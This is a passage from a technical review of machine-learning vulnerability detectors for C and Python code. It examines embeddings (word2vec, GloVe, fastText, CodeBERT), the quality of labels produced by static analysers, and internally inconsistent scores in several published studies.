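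                 E: matrix with 13 rows and 156 columns
```

The result is the column of E for that token. E starts with random values, and training adjusts them to reduce the classification error. If programmers use two library calls in similar contexts but only one of them tends to appear in functions labelled vulnerable, training can move their vectors apart, whereas word2vec would place them close together. The embedding is still static, so a token has the same vector wherever it appears. Adding a little random noise to the vectors during training reduced overfitting more than the usual remedies did.

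Russell and colleagues also tried initialising E with word2vec vectors trained on a much larger body of unlabelled code, but this brought only "minimal improvement" over random initialisation. Using fixed one-hot vectors instead of a learned embedding gave worse results.

Word2vec probably added so little because the vocabulary was small. The embedding matrix E has only 2,028 entries, and with about a million labelled functions for training, even uncommon tokens appeared often enough for the model to learn their vectors from the labels alone. VulDeePecker had 67 times as many distinct tokens and fewer than 50,000 training gadgets.

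A later experiment on the Draper data fits this explanation. In *VulBERTa*, Hanif and Maffeis (2022) used a vocabulary of up to 50,000 tokens, which preserves most names, whole or in pieces. They trained a transformer to fill in hidden tokens in 2.28 million functions, including the Draper functions, and passed its token vectors to a convolutional network. This network reached an F1 of 0.579, compared with 0.494 for a baseline convolutional network. The gain is sizeable, though the two networks may differ in other ways. Researchers tested GloVe and fastText vectors on the Draper data in 2023.

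### Filters over nine tokens

After the embedding, a function of 200 tokens is a table of 200 rows with 13 numbers each. The convolutional network slides 512 filters along this table. A filter is a pattern of nine rows, and at each position t the network calculates how well the nine tokens from t onwards match it:

```
a[t]    = ReLU(b + Σ over i of w[i] · e[t+i])      i from 0 to 8
feature = the largest a[t] in the function
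```

Here w[i] is the filter's i-th row, b is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The formula leaves out a step that rescales the values. Taking the largest value, called max-pooling, turns a function of any length into 512 numbers, each measuring how strongly one pattern matches at its best position.

Max-pooling discards where a pattern occurred and how often, so the model can use token order only within a nine-token window. In the repaired `greet`, `strlen` and `strcpy` are twelve tokens apart, so no window contains both. One window does contain `return` and `strcpy`, and a filter could learn that an early exit just before a copy suggests the code is safe. But that window doesn't include the `strlen` call, and with one more line of code between `return` and `strcpy`, they would no longer fit in the same window.

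The alternative was a recurrent network with two layers of GRUs, which can in principle carry information across the whole function. Its outputs also went through max-pooling. LSTMs performed as well as GRUs.

Two small layers then used the pooled features to classify each function as vulnerable or not. Russell and colleagues got better results on real code when they replaced these layers with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. They suspected that training the features and the classifier separately helped prevent overfitting.

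### The results, and the small gap to a bag of words

For comparison, the team trained a random forest on a bag of words, which records how often each token occurs in a function but not the order of the tokens. The table gives F1 and AUC for the Debian and GitHub functions ("real") and for the Juliet functions.

| Model | F1, real | F1, Juliet | AUC, real | AUC, Juliet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words, random forest | 0.498 | 0.786 | 0.883 | 0.913 |
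| Recurrent network | 0.532 | 0.807 | 0.896 | 0.923 |
| Convolutional network | 0.540 | 0.840 | 0.897 | 0.954 |
| Recurrent features, random forest | 0.552 | 0.813 | 0.899 | 0.934 |
| Convolutional features, random forest | 0.566 | 0.824 | 0.904 | 0.936 |

A good part of the difference between the F1 scores of 0.566 on real code and 0.840 on Juliet comes from the base rate. About 43 per cent of the Juliet test functions are vulnerable, so a program that flags every function would have an F1 of 0.60. On the real code, where 6.5 per cent are vulnerable, the same program would score 0.12. The results on the two test sets are much closer when measured by AUC, which does not depend on the base rate. Russell and colleagues attribute the better results on Juliet to its consistent style and its many examples of each flaw.

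An F1 in this range still means a lot of disagreement with the labels. Hanif and Maffeis's slightly higher score corresponds to a recall of 74 per cent and a precision of 48 per cent, so more than half of the alarms were for functions the dataset labels as not vulnerable.

The bag-of-words features did almost as well as the neural ones. With the same kind of classifier, convolutional features improved F1 on real code by only 0.068, and recurrent features did slightly worse than convolutional ones, even though recurrent networks can relate tokens that are farther apart. The team found that the bag-of-words model relied on tokens that indicate a function's length and complexity, and on combinations of calls that programmers often misuse, such as `memcpy` and `malloc`. A long function that copies memory is reasonable to suspect, but token counts can't show whether it checks the length of the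 data before copying it.

The labels could explain part of this. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) reports that Flawfinder mainly looks for calls to functions known to be risky and then examines their arguments. When a label depends on whether a risky call is present, counting calls predicts it well. The lexer could also be responsible, because token order is less informative when all variables look the same.

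However, Harer and colleagues found a similarly small gap without either of these conditions. Their lexer numbered the variables, and their labels came only from Clang, which follows the paths through a program. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model. A bag of words reached 0.44, a convolutional network that started from word2vec vectors reached 0.45, and a set of decision trees using the network's features reached 0.49. The gap therefore seems to be small mainly because the networks learned little from the order of the tokens, even where the labels depended on it. Order still matters for finding flaws, since a length check protects `greet` only if it comes before the copy.

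### What a score on these labels measures

Russell and colleagues considered other sources of labels. Running the programs was far too slow for millions of functions. Both people and learning algorithms were poor at using commit messages to predict which changes broke or repaired a project's automated build. Searching the messages for words such as "buggy" and "fixed" worked better, but it left too few functions and still required a lot of manual checking. Static analysers could label every function, and using three covered more kinds of flaw.

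The team kept only the types of finding that suggested likely security problems. For example, they kept Clang's warning about out-of-bounds array access but dropped Cppcheck's warning about an unused struct member. But this filter doesn't remove false warnings of the types they kept. If Flawfinder flags `strcpy` in the repaired `greet`, where the length check makes the call safe, the function still gets the label "vulnerable".

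A perfect score on the Debian and GitHub functions would only mean that a model had imitated the static analysers perfectly. If the model found a real flaw that the tools had missed, the test would count it as a false alarm and lower the model's score. Harer and colleagues describe their models as effective at "predicting the output of static analysis tools" and call the labelling the main limitation of their work.

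Imitating the analysers is not good enough, because they are often wrong on real code. Lipp and colleagues tested six of them, including Flawfinder, Cppcheck and a platform that runs Clang's analyser, on 192 known vulnerabilities. The best, a commercial tool, missed 47 per cent even when any warning in an affected function counted as a success. Under the strictest rule, which required a warning of the right class in every affected function, it missed 80 per cent.

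In *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024) ran five static analysers on 815 code changes that had contributed to real vulnerabilities. At least 76 per cent of the warnings in vulnerable functions were unrelated to the vulnerability, and none of the tools gave a warning for 22 per cent of the changes. A function in the Draper data can therefore be correctly labelled as vulnerable because of an unrelated warning, and a model trained on that label will learn the pattern that triggered the warning rather than the vulnerability.

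Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Software Vulnerability Detection via Deep Learning over Disaggregated Code Graph Representation* (2021) calls the labels "an imperfect but acceptable approximation". *ROMEO* (2021) objects that a model can learn the tools' rules and will then make similar errors. This objection is the stronger argument because a network can average out random mistakes in its training data, but an analyser makes the same mistake every time its rule applies, so the network can learn the mistake as a pattern. Averaging also doesn't help when the mistakes are in the test set.

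Labelling functions with static analysers remains attractive because it takes little effort. *LLMVul* (2026), a dataset of functions written by language models, also takes its labels from a combination of three tools, including Flawfinder. Human raters checked 100 of the functions.

### Did the model beat its teachers?

Juliet's labels are reliable, so it can be used to test whether the models' predictions are correct. On Juliet, the convolutional network had an F1 of 0.840, far above the 0.45 of Clang, the best of the three tools. This looks like evidence that a model can learn from the tools and then outperform them.

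The network's win over the static analysers on Juliet is weaker evidence than it seems. Russell and colleagues combined Juliet with the real code before splitting the data, so the network trained on Juliet functions with their true labels, while the tools applied only general rules. Even the bag of words, at 0.786, easily beat all three tools. Clang was also a weak baseline on this measure, scoring below the 0.60 that comes from flagging everything. A fair test would train the network only on tool-labelled code and then run it on Juliet, but the study did not include one.

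### A second paper with the same title

Seas, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) published another paper called *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Deep Representation Learning*, which appeared online again in February 2026. They trained a convolutional network on the C functions from the Draper dataset, with the analysers' labels, and on 7,250 Juliet functions. Their lexer has 91 token types and gives every number the same token, so array sizes disappear as well. The network sorts functions into four groups of flaws and one "clean" group.

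They report higher precision than the 2018 study at the same recall. For buffer errors at 40 per cent recall, their precision is about 80 per cent and the older model's is below 60. But they measured their own model on Juliet and took the older model's figures from the Debian and GitHub functions. The 2018 models did far better on Juliet than on real code, so the comparison does not show that the new network is better.

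Seas and colleagues' test on the Linux kernel is more useful, because the labels came from people who had read the patches. The network detected one of the 41 functions with a known flaw. When they trained it on all of their Juliet functions instead of 80 per cent, it detected four, all with buffer overflows. In the function it detected both times, the programmer had used `strncpy` but set its limit to the length of the incoming text instead of the size of the destination.

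## GloVe and fastText applied to the Draper data (2023)

Russell and colleagues (2018) gained almost nothing by starting their embedding from word2vec vectors. In *Feature Engineering-Based Detection of Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in Source Code*, Akter, Shahriar and colleagues (2023) reported better results with two other static embeddings, GloVe and fastText. On part of the Draper dataset, these embeddings raised the accuracy of nearly all the networks tested, and the best models reached 95 per cent. But the paper's tables contain impossible combinations of scores, and the paper omits details needed to interpret the remaining figures.

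### GloVe: count first, then train

Word2vec learns from one window of text at a time. In *GloVe*, Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) argued that this fails to exploit the repetition in a large text. Their method, GloVe (Global Vectors), first makes one pass through the text to fill in a table X, where X[i, j] measures how often token j occurs near token i. They counted neighbours up to ten words away on each side, adding 1/d to the count for a neighbour d words away so that closer words had more weight.

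For a small example, take these three pieces of code, one per line, with a window of two tokens on each side that stops at the end of the line:

```c
strcpy(buf, name)
strncpy(buf, name, 19)
strlen(name)
```

Part of the resulting table looks like this:

| Token | `(` | `buf` | `,` | `name` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `strncpy` | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `strlen` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
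| `buf` | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| `name` | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The rows for `strcpy` and `strncpy` are identical, although only `strncpy` limits how much it copies. With a window of ten, the limit of 19 would also count as a neighbour of `strncpy`, but because it is six tokens away, it would add only 1/6 to the co-occurrence count.

Like word2vec, GloVe gives each token two vectors, v for the token itself and u for its role as a neighbour. Training minimises

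```
J = Σ over i, j of f(X[i,j]) × (v[i] · u[j] + b[i] + c[j] − log X[i,j])²

f(x) = (x / 100)^(3/4)    if x is below 100
f(x) = 1                  otherwise
```

For each cell of the table, the dot product of the two tokens' vectors plus a constant for each token (b and c) should equal the logarithm of the count. The constants account for how common each token is overall, so the vector for an opening bracket doesn't have to resemble those of all the tokens around it.

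Suppose `strcpy` and `buf` have a co-occurrence count of 100. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so if the current vectors and constants give 4.0, the squared error is 0.36. This error has a weight of 1. The same error for a pair with a count of 1 has a weight of only about 0.03, since a single occurrence may be chance. Pairs that never occur together have a weight of zero, so training skips them. Pennington and colleagues put the share of such pairs at 75 to 95 per cent.

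Because GloVe uses logarithms, differences between vectors reflect ratios of counts. In six billion words of English, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was about 12 times as likely to occur near "steam" as near "ice". "Water" and "fashion" were each about as likely to occur near one as the other. In C code, `sizeof` probably occurs more often near `strncpy` than near `strcpy`, because programmers use it to limit how much `strncpy` copies. GloVe could therefore learn to separate the two functions if its training text contained enough C.

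After training, Pennington and colleagues add v and u to get a token's final vector. They tested the vectors on questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Berlin is to what?" Accuracy was 71.7 per cent for GloVe and 69.1 per cent for skip-gram trained on the same text. They describe counting and prediction methods as "not dramatically different at a fundamental level", because both depend on which words occur together. Switching from word2vec to GloVe is therefore unlikely to give a vulnerability detector a new kind of information.

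### fastText: vectors built from pieces of names

Neither word2vec nor GloVe has a vector for a token that was missing from its training text. This is a problem for source code, where programmers constantly invent names. VulDeePecker and the Draper network avoided it by replacing those names with generic tokens. FastText can keep the names because it builds each token's vector from its spelling.

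Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, add `<` and `>` to mark the beginning and end of a word, then split it into n-grams, which are runs of n characters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the 3-grams of "where" as `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere` and `re>`. Each n-gram g has its own vector z, and the vector of a word a is the sum:

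```
v[a] = Σ over the n-grams g of a of z[g]
```

In fastText, Bojanowski and colleagues split each word into all its n-grams of three to six characters and also include the whole word as one of the pieces. Training otherwise works as in skip-gram with negative sampling.

The two copying functions have these 3-grams:

| Function | 3-grams |
|---|---|
| `strcpy` | `<st` `str` `trc` `rcp` `cpy` `py>` |
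| `strncpy` | `<st` `str` `trn` `rnc` `ncp` `cpy` `py>` |

With `<` and `>` marking word boundaries, `strcpy` has six character trigrams and `strncpy` has seven, and they share four: `<st`, `str`, `cpy` and `py>`. The fastText vectors for the unbounded and bounded copy functions are therefore similar even before training on how programmers use them.

The overlap is smaller with the full set of n-grams. `strcpy` has 19 pieces and `strncpy` has 23, and they share six. `strcpy` also shares six pieces with `strcat`, which has no limit either, so overlap doesn't indicate which functions are safe. The piece `strn` is a better clue. It appears in both `strncpy` and `strncat`, the bounded version of `strcat`, and training could associate it with the presence of a limit. But it also appears in `strncmp`, which only compares two strings.

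Some overlaps are pure accident. `printf` contains the 3-gram `int`, so its vector shares a component with that of the keyword `int`.

fastText mainly helps with names that were not in its training data. A new variable called `username_len` gets a vector built partly from the pieces of `username` and `len`, so the vector will probably resemble those of other names for lengths. In Bojanowski and colleagues' tests on ordinary language, using word pieces helped more with the form of words than with their meaning. In Czech, where words have many endings, accuracy on grammatical analogies rose from 52.8 per cent with skip-gram to 77.8 per cent with fastText. On analogies of meaning it rose only from 25.7 to 27.5 per cent, and in English it fell slightly, from 78.5 to 77.8 per cent.

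### What these vectors leave out

GloVe and fastText trained on code can give `strcpy` and `strcat` similar vectors because programmers use them in similar ways. FastText can also relate `buf_len` to `buffer_length` by their spelling. A detector can use these similarities to apply what it has learned about a common function or name to a rare one.

A static embedding gives a token the same vector everywhere it appears. The token `name` has the same vector whether the variable holds a fixed string or text that an attacker typed, so the vector does not show where the data came from or where it goes next.

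Numbers are also a problem for these embeddings. Training places `10` and `20` according to the tokens around them, and both are common as array sizes. No step in training encodes that 20 is larger than 10, but detecting an overflow when a program copies 20 characters into an array of 10 depends on that comparison.

The vectors also do not encode token order. If a programmer moves the length check in `greet` below the call to `strcpy`, every token keeps the same vector, so a sequence model has to learn from labelled functions that the order matters.

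### Seven models and an ensemble

Akter and colleagues studied only CWE-119. They trained on 100,000 functions, validated on 20,000 and tested on 10,000, about a tenth of the Draper dataset in total. They compared two kinds of input. For the simpler one, a tokenizer from the Keras library replaced each token with its index in a vocabulary. For the other, they stacked two pre-trained vectors for each token, one from GloVe and one from fastText.

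"Pre-trained" means the vectors had already been learned from other text. The paper does not identify that text, but Pennington and colleagues trained GloVe on Wikipedia, news and web pages. *Learning Algorithms in Static Analysis of Web Applications* (2022) argues that the relations between words in everyday text do not carry over to programming, so its researchers rejected pre-trained vectors and trained word2vec on their own code.

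Word vectors learned from English text are largely unsuited to C code, though some words, such as "length" and "copy", mean much the same in both. The word "free" refers to prices or liberty in English, but in C it releases memory. A library function such as `strcpy` may have no GloVe vector if it was too rare in the English text. FastText would still produce one, but from pieces like `str`, which it would have learned mostly from words such as "street" and "strong".

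The seven models were a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM, an LSTM autoencoder, word2vec, BERT and GPT-2. An autoencoder learns to compress a sequence and reconstruct it. Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 are transformers pretrained on large amounts of text.

Word2vec is an odd choice here because it produces vectors, not classifications. The paper does not explain how its vectors were used to classify code, or how the GloVe and fastText vectors were used in BERT and GPT-2, which normally use their own token vectors.

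The researchers' own proposal was an ensemble of the five models other than BERT and GPT-2. Each model gives a probability p that a function is vulnerable, and a logistic regression, fitted on the validation set, combines the five:

```
y = σ(w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + w3 × p3 + w4 × p4 + w5 × p5)
```

As printed, this formula can't give a y below 0.5 if all the weights are positive, because probabilities are never negative. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the ensemble would flag every function. Logistic regression normally includes a constant that prevents this, so the researchers probably omitted it only from the description.

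### Preparing C code as if it were English

Akter and colleagues also prepared the code with three methods from natural-language processing. Stop-word removal deletes very common words that carry little information. Stemming cuts words to a root, so "consigned" and "consigning" both become "consign". Lemmatization replaces a word with its dictionary form, such as "write" for "wrote". These steps can help a program identify the topic of an English text, where "if" and "for" matter little.

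In C, `if` introduces a check and `for` introduces a loop. Both words are on a standard stop word list, *An English stop word list*, published by the text-processing project Snowball. The list also includes `while`, `do` and `i`, the most common name for a loop counter. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Stopwords*, there is no universal list because which words are uninformative depends on the application. Akter and colleagues do not name the list they used.

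Stemming can damage code too. Snowball's *The English (Porter2) stemming algorithm* turns "consistory" into "consistori", and the same rule would turn `strcpy` into `strcpi`. A pre-trained GloVe file is very unlikely to have a vector for `strcpi`.

The tokenizer could do the most harm. By default, the Keras class that numbers tokens converts text to lower case and removes all punctuation except the apostrophe, according to its TensorFlow documentation, *tf.keras.preprocessing.text.Tokenizer*. The removed characters include `<`, `>`, `=`, `+`, `-`, `*`, `&`, square brackets and the underscore. A copy of the Keras source code on the package host Gemfury replaces each one with a space.

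The paper's own example of a buffer overflow shows why this matters. It contains a loop that fills an array of 10 characters:

```c
for (int i = 0; i <= 10; i++)
    buf[i] = 'B';
```

The array's positions are numbered 0 to 9, so the loop writes one character too many. Changing `<=` to `<` fixes it. With the default settings, however, the flawed loop and the fixed one produce exactly the same tokens:

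```
for int i 0 i 10 i buf i 'b'
```

Removing Snowball's stop words would then leave only `int 0 10 buf 'b'`. No embedding or network could recover the difference between the two loops from this input. The defaults also erase the difference between `=` (assignment) and `==` (comparison), and between a pointer `p` and the data it points to, `*p`.

Akter and colleagues may have changed these defaults, but the paper does not state its settings, and the clues are inconclusive. Its list of the most common tokens begins with `=` (505,570 occurrences) and includes `==` and `*`, but the count may come from the raw code instead of the tokenizer's output. The paper also mentions the methods `tokenize()` and `detokenize()`, which belong to another class, described in Keras' *Tokenizer base class*, but its description of numbering the tokens fits the class with the punctuation filter.

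The same list contains "the" 71,595 times and the mark that opens a comment 51,910 times, so the counted code still had its comments. Russell and colleagues had removed comments before training, but Akter and colleagues do not mention doing so. If the comments stayed in, some of the reported improvement could come from them, because vectors trained on English would suit comments better than code.

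Mouine, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Contributing Factors for Vulnerability Detection in Machine Learning*, compared preprocessing with and without symbols and comments on 17 Java projects. Their best combination of methods kept all the tokens. This makes it hard to justify discarding punctuation by default, although the result is for Java and the best combination also depended on the classifier.

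### Scores that cannot be right

The table compares accuracy with and without the stacked vectors. The last three columns give the other scores with the vectors.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| LSTM | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
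| Word2vec | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| BERT | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Ensemble | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The abstract states that every model became more accurate with the vectors, but the autoencoder became slightly less accurate. A more serious problem is that most of the F1 scores are impossible. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it must lie between them, but the table lists an F1 of 0.97 for the simple recurrent network, whose precision and recall are both 0.93. F1 is higher than both precision and recall in seven of the table's eight rows, and in three of the eight rows in the paper's table without embeddings.

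Neither rounding nor averaging can explain a gap of four points. Researchers sometimes calculate precision, recall and F1 separately for the vulnerable and the safe class, then average each score over the two. Within each class, F1 is at most the midpoint between precision and recall, so the averaged F1 cannot exceed both the averaged precision and the averaged recall if all three averages use the same class weights.

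Some of the accuracy figures are also impossible given the other scores. Without embeddings, the ensemble has a precision of 0.99, a recall of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.94. That precision and recall imply about 1 false alarm and 2 missed flaws for every 100 vulnerable functions. Safe functions that the model passes correctly only raise the accuracy, so it must be at least 97 per cent, or 96 per cent after allowing for rounding. Word2vec with the added vectors has the same problem, with a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.94.

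The running times are also puzzling. Akter and colleagues write that embeddings make the models slower, but the simple recurrent network took 42 minutes and 8 seconds both with and without them, and the bidirectional LSTM's time fell from 2 hours 5 minutes without them to 45 minutes with them.

The ensemble's four scores with embeddings match those in an earlier paper with the same lead author. In *Automated Vulnerability Detection in Source Code Using Quantum Natural Language Processing*, Akter, Shahriar and Bhuiya (2023) report 95 per cent accuracy, 97 per cent precision, 98 per cent recall and 99 per cent F1 for an LSTM adapted to quantum computing. GPT-2 also has these scores in the table above. Different models can have equal scores after rounding, but these three share an F1 that is too high for their precision and recall.

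These checks show that some of the figures are wrong, but not which ones. The accuracies could be correct if all the mistakes are in the other columns.

### What 95 per cent accuracy means here

Even if the 95 per cent accuracy is correct, it could be good or poor depending on how many of the test functions are vulnerable, which Akter and colleagues do not report.

CWE-119 is rare in the full Draper dataset. *Software Vulnerability Prediction Knowledge Transferring Between Programming Languages* (2023) reports it in 1.9 per cent of functions. An estimate from Russell and colleagues' figures is about 1.3 per cent, since 6.8 per cent of the functions had a security finding and 18.9 per cent of those findings were of this type. On a test set with the same proportions, a program that always answered "not vulnerable" would be right about 98 to 99 per cent of the time, which is more often than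 any of the eight models would be.

The test set may have had different proportions. The quantum LSTM paper describes using only "balanced portions" of the data, with almost equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. Its counts for common tokens such as `=`, `if` and `return` are identical to those in the later paper, so both papers probably started from the same code.

But the Draper dataset has too few functions with CWE-119 for a balanced set of 130,000, which would need 65,000 of them. Only about 24,000 of its 1.27 million functions (1.9 per cent) have the weakness. Even if Akter and colleagues used all of them, about 81 per cent of their set would be safe functions. They could have balanced the data by repeating vulnerable functions, but doing so before splitting the data would have caused leakage between the training and test sets.

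If no functions were repeated or added, always answering "not vulnerable" would score between about 81 and 99 per cent on the data as a whole. The models' 95 per cent could be a clear improvement on that score or worse than it. A table of true and false positives and negatives would settle this and show which of the inconsistent scores are wrong.

The paper's comparison with earlier work doesn't help in judging the new model. It compares the model's accuracy of 95 per cent with Russell and colleagues' F1 of 56.6 per cent, but accuracy and F1 are different measures. Always answering "not vulnerable" would give an accuracy of 93.5 per cent on the real code in the Draper test set. The comparison also lists a result by Harer and colleagues as an F1 of 49.99 per cent, although the paper's literature review correctly gives their 0.49 as the area under the precision-recall curve. Two other entries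 concern Twitter posts and news articles, not source code.

### What the study shows about the embeddings

If the accuracies are correct, the LSTM's improvement from 0.90 to 0.92 means about 200 more functions classified correctly out of 10,000, which is more than the choice of test functions would normally produce by chance. But the paper gives only one result for each model and input, so it does not show how much accuracy varies when the same network is retrained from a different random start. The ensemble's accuracy improved less, from 0.94 to 0.95, and its reported precision fell from 0.99 to 0.97.

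A larger problem is the baseline, which uses numbers from the Keras tokenizer. These numbers are arbitrary labels, so if `strcpy` is token 412 and `return` is token 413, the two are no more alike than any other pair. If a network receives the numbers directly, the distances between them are meaningless, and almost any set of vectors might improve its results. Keras users normally add a layer that learns a vector for each token, but the paper does not make clear whether the baseline had one.

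Testing whether pre-trained vectors help requires comparing them with vectors that start at random and are learned with the rest of the network. Russell and colleagues made such a comparison and found that pre-training gave minimal gain. Their result is better evidence, but it does not settle the question for GloVe and fastText, because their study used word2vec and a very small vocabulary.

Akter and colleagues always used GloVe and fastText together, so their study can't show whether either one helps alone. For instance, it doesn't test whether fastText's method of building vectors from spelling helps with unfamiliar names. The results also leave open whether these embeddings improve vulnerability detection at all.

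Mouine and colleagues compared embeddings separately, training word2vec and fastText on code and testing a bag of words as an alternative. They combined each with a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. The bag of words with a random forest consistently improved accuracy by about 4 per cent over the other combinations. Token counts contain no information about similar meanings or spellings, so that information gave the word vectors no advantage in this test. It might still help the neural network, since the best combination used a random forest.

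The classifier can greatly affect comparisons between embeddings. *Optimizing Code Embeddings and ML Classifiers for Python Source Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) compares word2vec with CodeBERT, a transformer whose vector for each token depends on the surrounding code. For flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, a bidirectional LSTM had a precision of 97.2 per cent with word2vec and 68.4 per cent with CodeBERT. With a convolutional network, the figures were 97.4 and 93.1 per cent, a gap of about 4 points instead of 29.

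## One LSTM, three embeddings: word2vec, fastText and CodeBERT on Python code (2021)

In *A Comparison of Different Source Code Representation Methods for Vulnerability Prediction* (2021), Bagheri and Hegedűs trained the same LSTM design on Python code with three kinds of token vector: word2vec, fastText, and the output of CodeBERT, a transformer from Microsoft. They tested each embedding separately, whereas Akter and colleagues tested GloVe and fastText only in combination. CodeBERT scored highest overall, but almost all of its precision, recall and F1 figures also appear in another paper as results for word2vec.

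### Code from before and after a fix

Python programs rarely have buffer overflows, because the language checks the bounds of its lists itself. The study covers six types of flaw that are common in web applications:

- SQL injection: a visitor's text becomes part of a database command.
- Command injection: a visitor's text becomes part of an operating-system command.
- Remote code execution: an attacker runs program code on the server over the network.
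- Cross-site scripting (XSS): an attacker's script ends up in a page that other people open.
- Cross-site request forgery (XSRF): a logged-in user's browser sends a request that the user did not intend.
- Path disclosure: an attacker reaches files outside the folder that visitors may see.

This is an SQL injection and its repair:

```python
# before
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

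# after
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = %s", (name,))
```

In the first version, a visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name gets every user's records, because the database reads part of the name as a command. The second version prevents this by making the database treat the whole name as data.

Bagheri and Hegedűs searched GitHub for commits whose messages contained terms such as "sql injection", "XSS" or "sanitize". They extracted 140,000 snippets from about 70,000 commits in 14,000 projects. They labelled the code before each fix as "vulnerable" and the code after it as "not vulnerable", and removed the comments.

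A keyword in a commit message is weak evidence for a label. Bagheri and Hegedűs checked a small sample by hand and found most of it accurate, but in a later paper, *Towards a Block-Level ML-Based Python Vulnerability Detection Tool* (2024), they report that the keyword "brute force" often matched programs that solved a problem by brute force, not defences against an attack. Some commits also changed files that may have been unrelated to the flaw named in the message.

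For word2vec and fastText, they trained the vectors on 11 million lines of Python from 38 popular projects. CodeBERT came already trained.

### How CodeBERT uses context

Consider two short pieces of Python:

```python
cmd = "ls"
subprocess.call(cmd, shell=True)
```

```python
cmd = request.args["cmd"]
subprocess.call(cmd, shell=True)
```

The second line is the same in both pieces and passes `cmd` to the operating system as a command. In the first piece, the command always lists the files in a folder. In the second, it comes from a website visitor, who could send a command that deletes the files instead.

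Word2vec and fastText give `cmd` in the second line the same vector in both cases. CodeBERT's embeddings are contextual, meaning they also depend on the surrounding tokens, so `cmd` gets a different vector in each case.

CodeBERT first splits the code into subword tokens. Common names stay whole, while a rare one such as `sanitize_html` breaks into shorter pieces that are frequent in the training text. FastText also uses pieces of names but adds them up into one vector per name, whereas CodeBERT keeps each piece as a separate token. Each token starts with a static vector, combined with a vector that encodes its position.

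The next step, self-attention, mixes information from all the tokens. If x[i] is the current vector of token i, CodeBERT calculates

```
q[i] = Q × x[i]        k[i] = K × x[i]        v[i] = V × x[i]

a[i,j] = exp(q[i] · k[j] / √d) / (Σ over all tokens m of exp(q[i] · k[m] / √d))

z[i] = Σ over all tokens j of a[i,j] × v[j]
```

Training sets the matrices Q, K and V, and d is the length of the vectors q and k. The weight a[i,j] determines how much token j contributes to the new vector of token i, and the weights for each i add up to 1.

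Suppose the text had only three tokens, and the values of q · k / √d for `cmd` were 2 with `request`, 1 with `call` and 0 with `cmd` itself. The weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of the new vector for `cmd` would come from `request`. The code with the fixed command has no `request`, so `cmd` gets a different vector there.

CodeBERT runs several such calculations in parallel, passes the results through a small network, and repeats this in each layer. Self-attention connects any two tokens directly, whereas an LSTM has to carry information about `request` through every token in between.

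CodeBERT learned its matrices mainly through training that hides some tokens and adjusts the model to make the correct ones more probable, given the tokens on both sides. For example, it can predict `True` as the hidden token in `subprocess.call(cmd, shell=___)` without determining whether an attacker controls `cmd`. The training text included code paired with descriptions in ordinary language, but no vulnerability labels. CodeBERT's vector for `cmd` can contain information about where the value came from, but pre-training doesn't specifically teach the model to separate safe sources from dangerous ones.

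Bagheri and Hegedűs gave the LSTM CodeBERT's output vectors in place of word2vec's. This does not isolate the effect of CodeBERT's use of context, because CodeBERT also differs from word2vec and fastText in its training data and in how it splits code into tokens. Either difference could change the scores.

### The scores

The table gives the results in per cent.

| | word2vec | fastText | CodeBERT |
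|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91.0 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Average precision | 88.2 | 86.4 | 91.4 |
| Average recall | 86.1 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| Average F1 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 87.1 |
| F1, SQL injection | 86.1 | 85.0 | 80.1 |
| F1, cross-site scripting | 84.2 | 82.2 | 86.0 |
| F1, command injection | 84.0 | 88.1 | 90.5 |
| F1, cross-site request forgery | 85.9 | 81.9 | 89.0 |
| F1, remote code execution | 85.8 | 83.7 | 88.8 |
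| F1, path disclosure | 86.1 | 81.5 | 88.1 |

CodeBERT had the best F1 for every flaw type except SQL injection, where word2vec led it by six points. CodeBERT's advantage came from precision, but its average recall was the lowest of the three. Bagheri and Hegedűs did not consider the overall differences significant. The ranking also changed with the size of the LSTM, with word2vec doing better in small networks and CodeBERT in large ones.

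The paper's averages are unreliable. For fastText, the text swaps the precision and recall from the table, then gives a second set of averages (90 per cent precision, 81 recall and 82 F1). For CodeBERT, the paper reports an average accuracy of 93.8 per cent, but the mean of the six accuracies is 92.8. Using plain means for both CodeBERT and word2vec reduces CodeBERT's lead from 2.8 percentage points to 2.2.

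### The same figures in VUDENC

Comparing the CodeBERT results with those in *VUDENC* (Wartschinski, Noller and colleagues, 2022) reveals a more serious problem. VUDENC detects vulnerabilities in Python code using word2vec and an LSTM. It covers the same six flaw types plus open redirect, in which a website forwards visitors to an address that an attacker chose. Bagheri and Hegedűs drew on an earlier thesis by Wartschinski for their method of finding the code that a fix affects.

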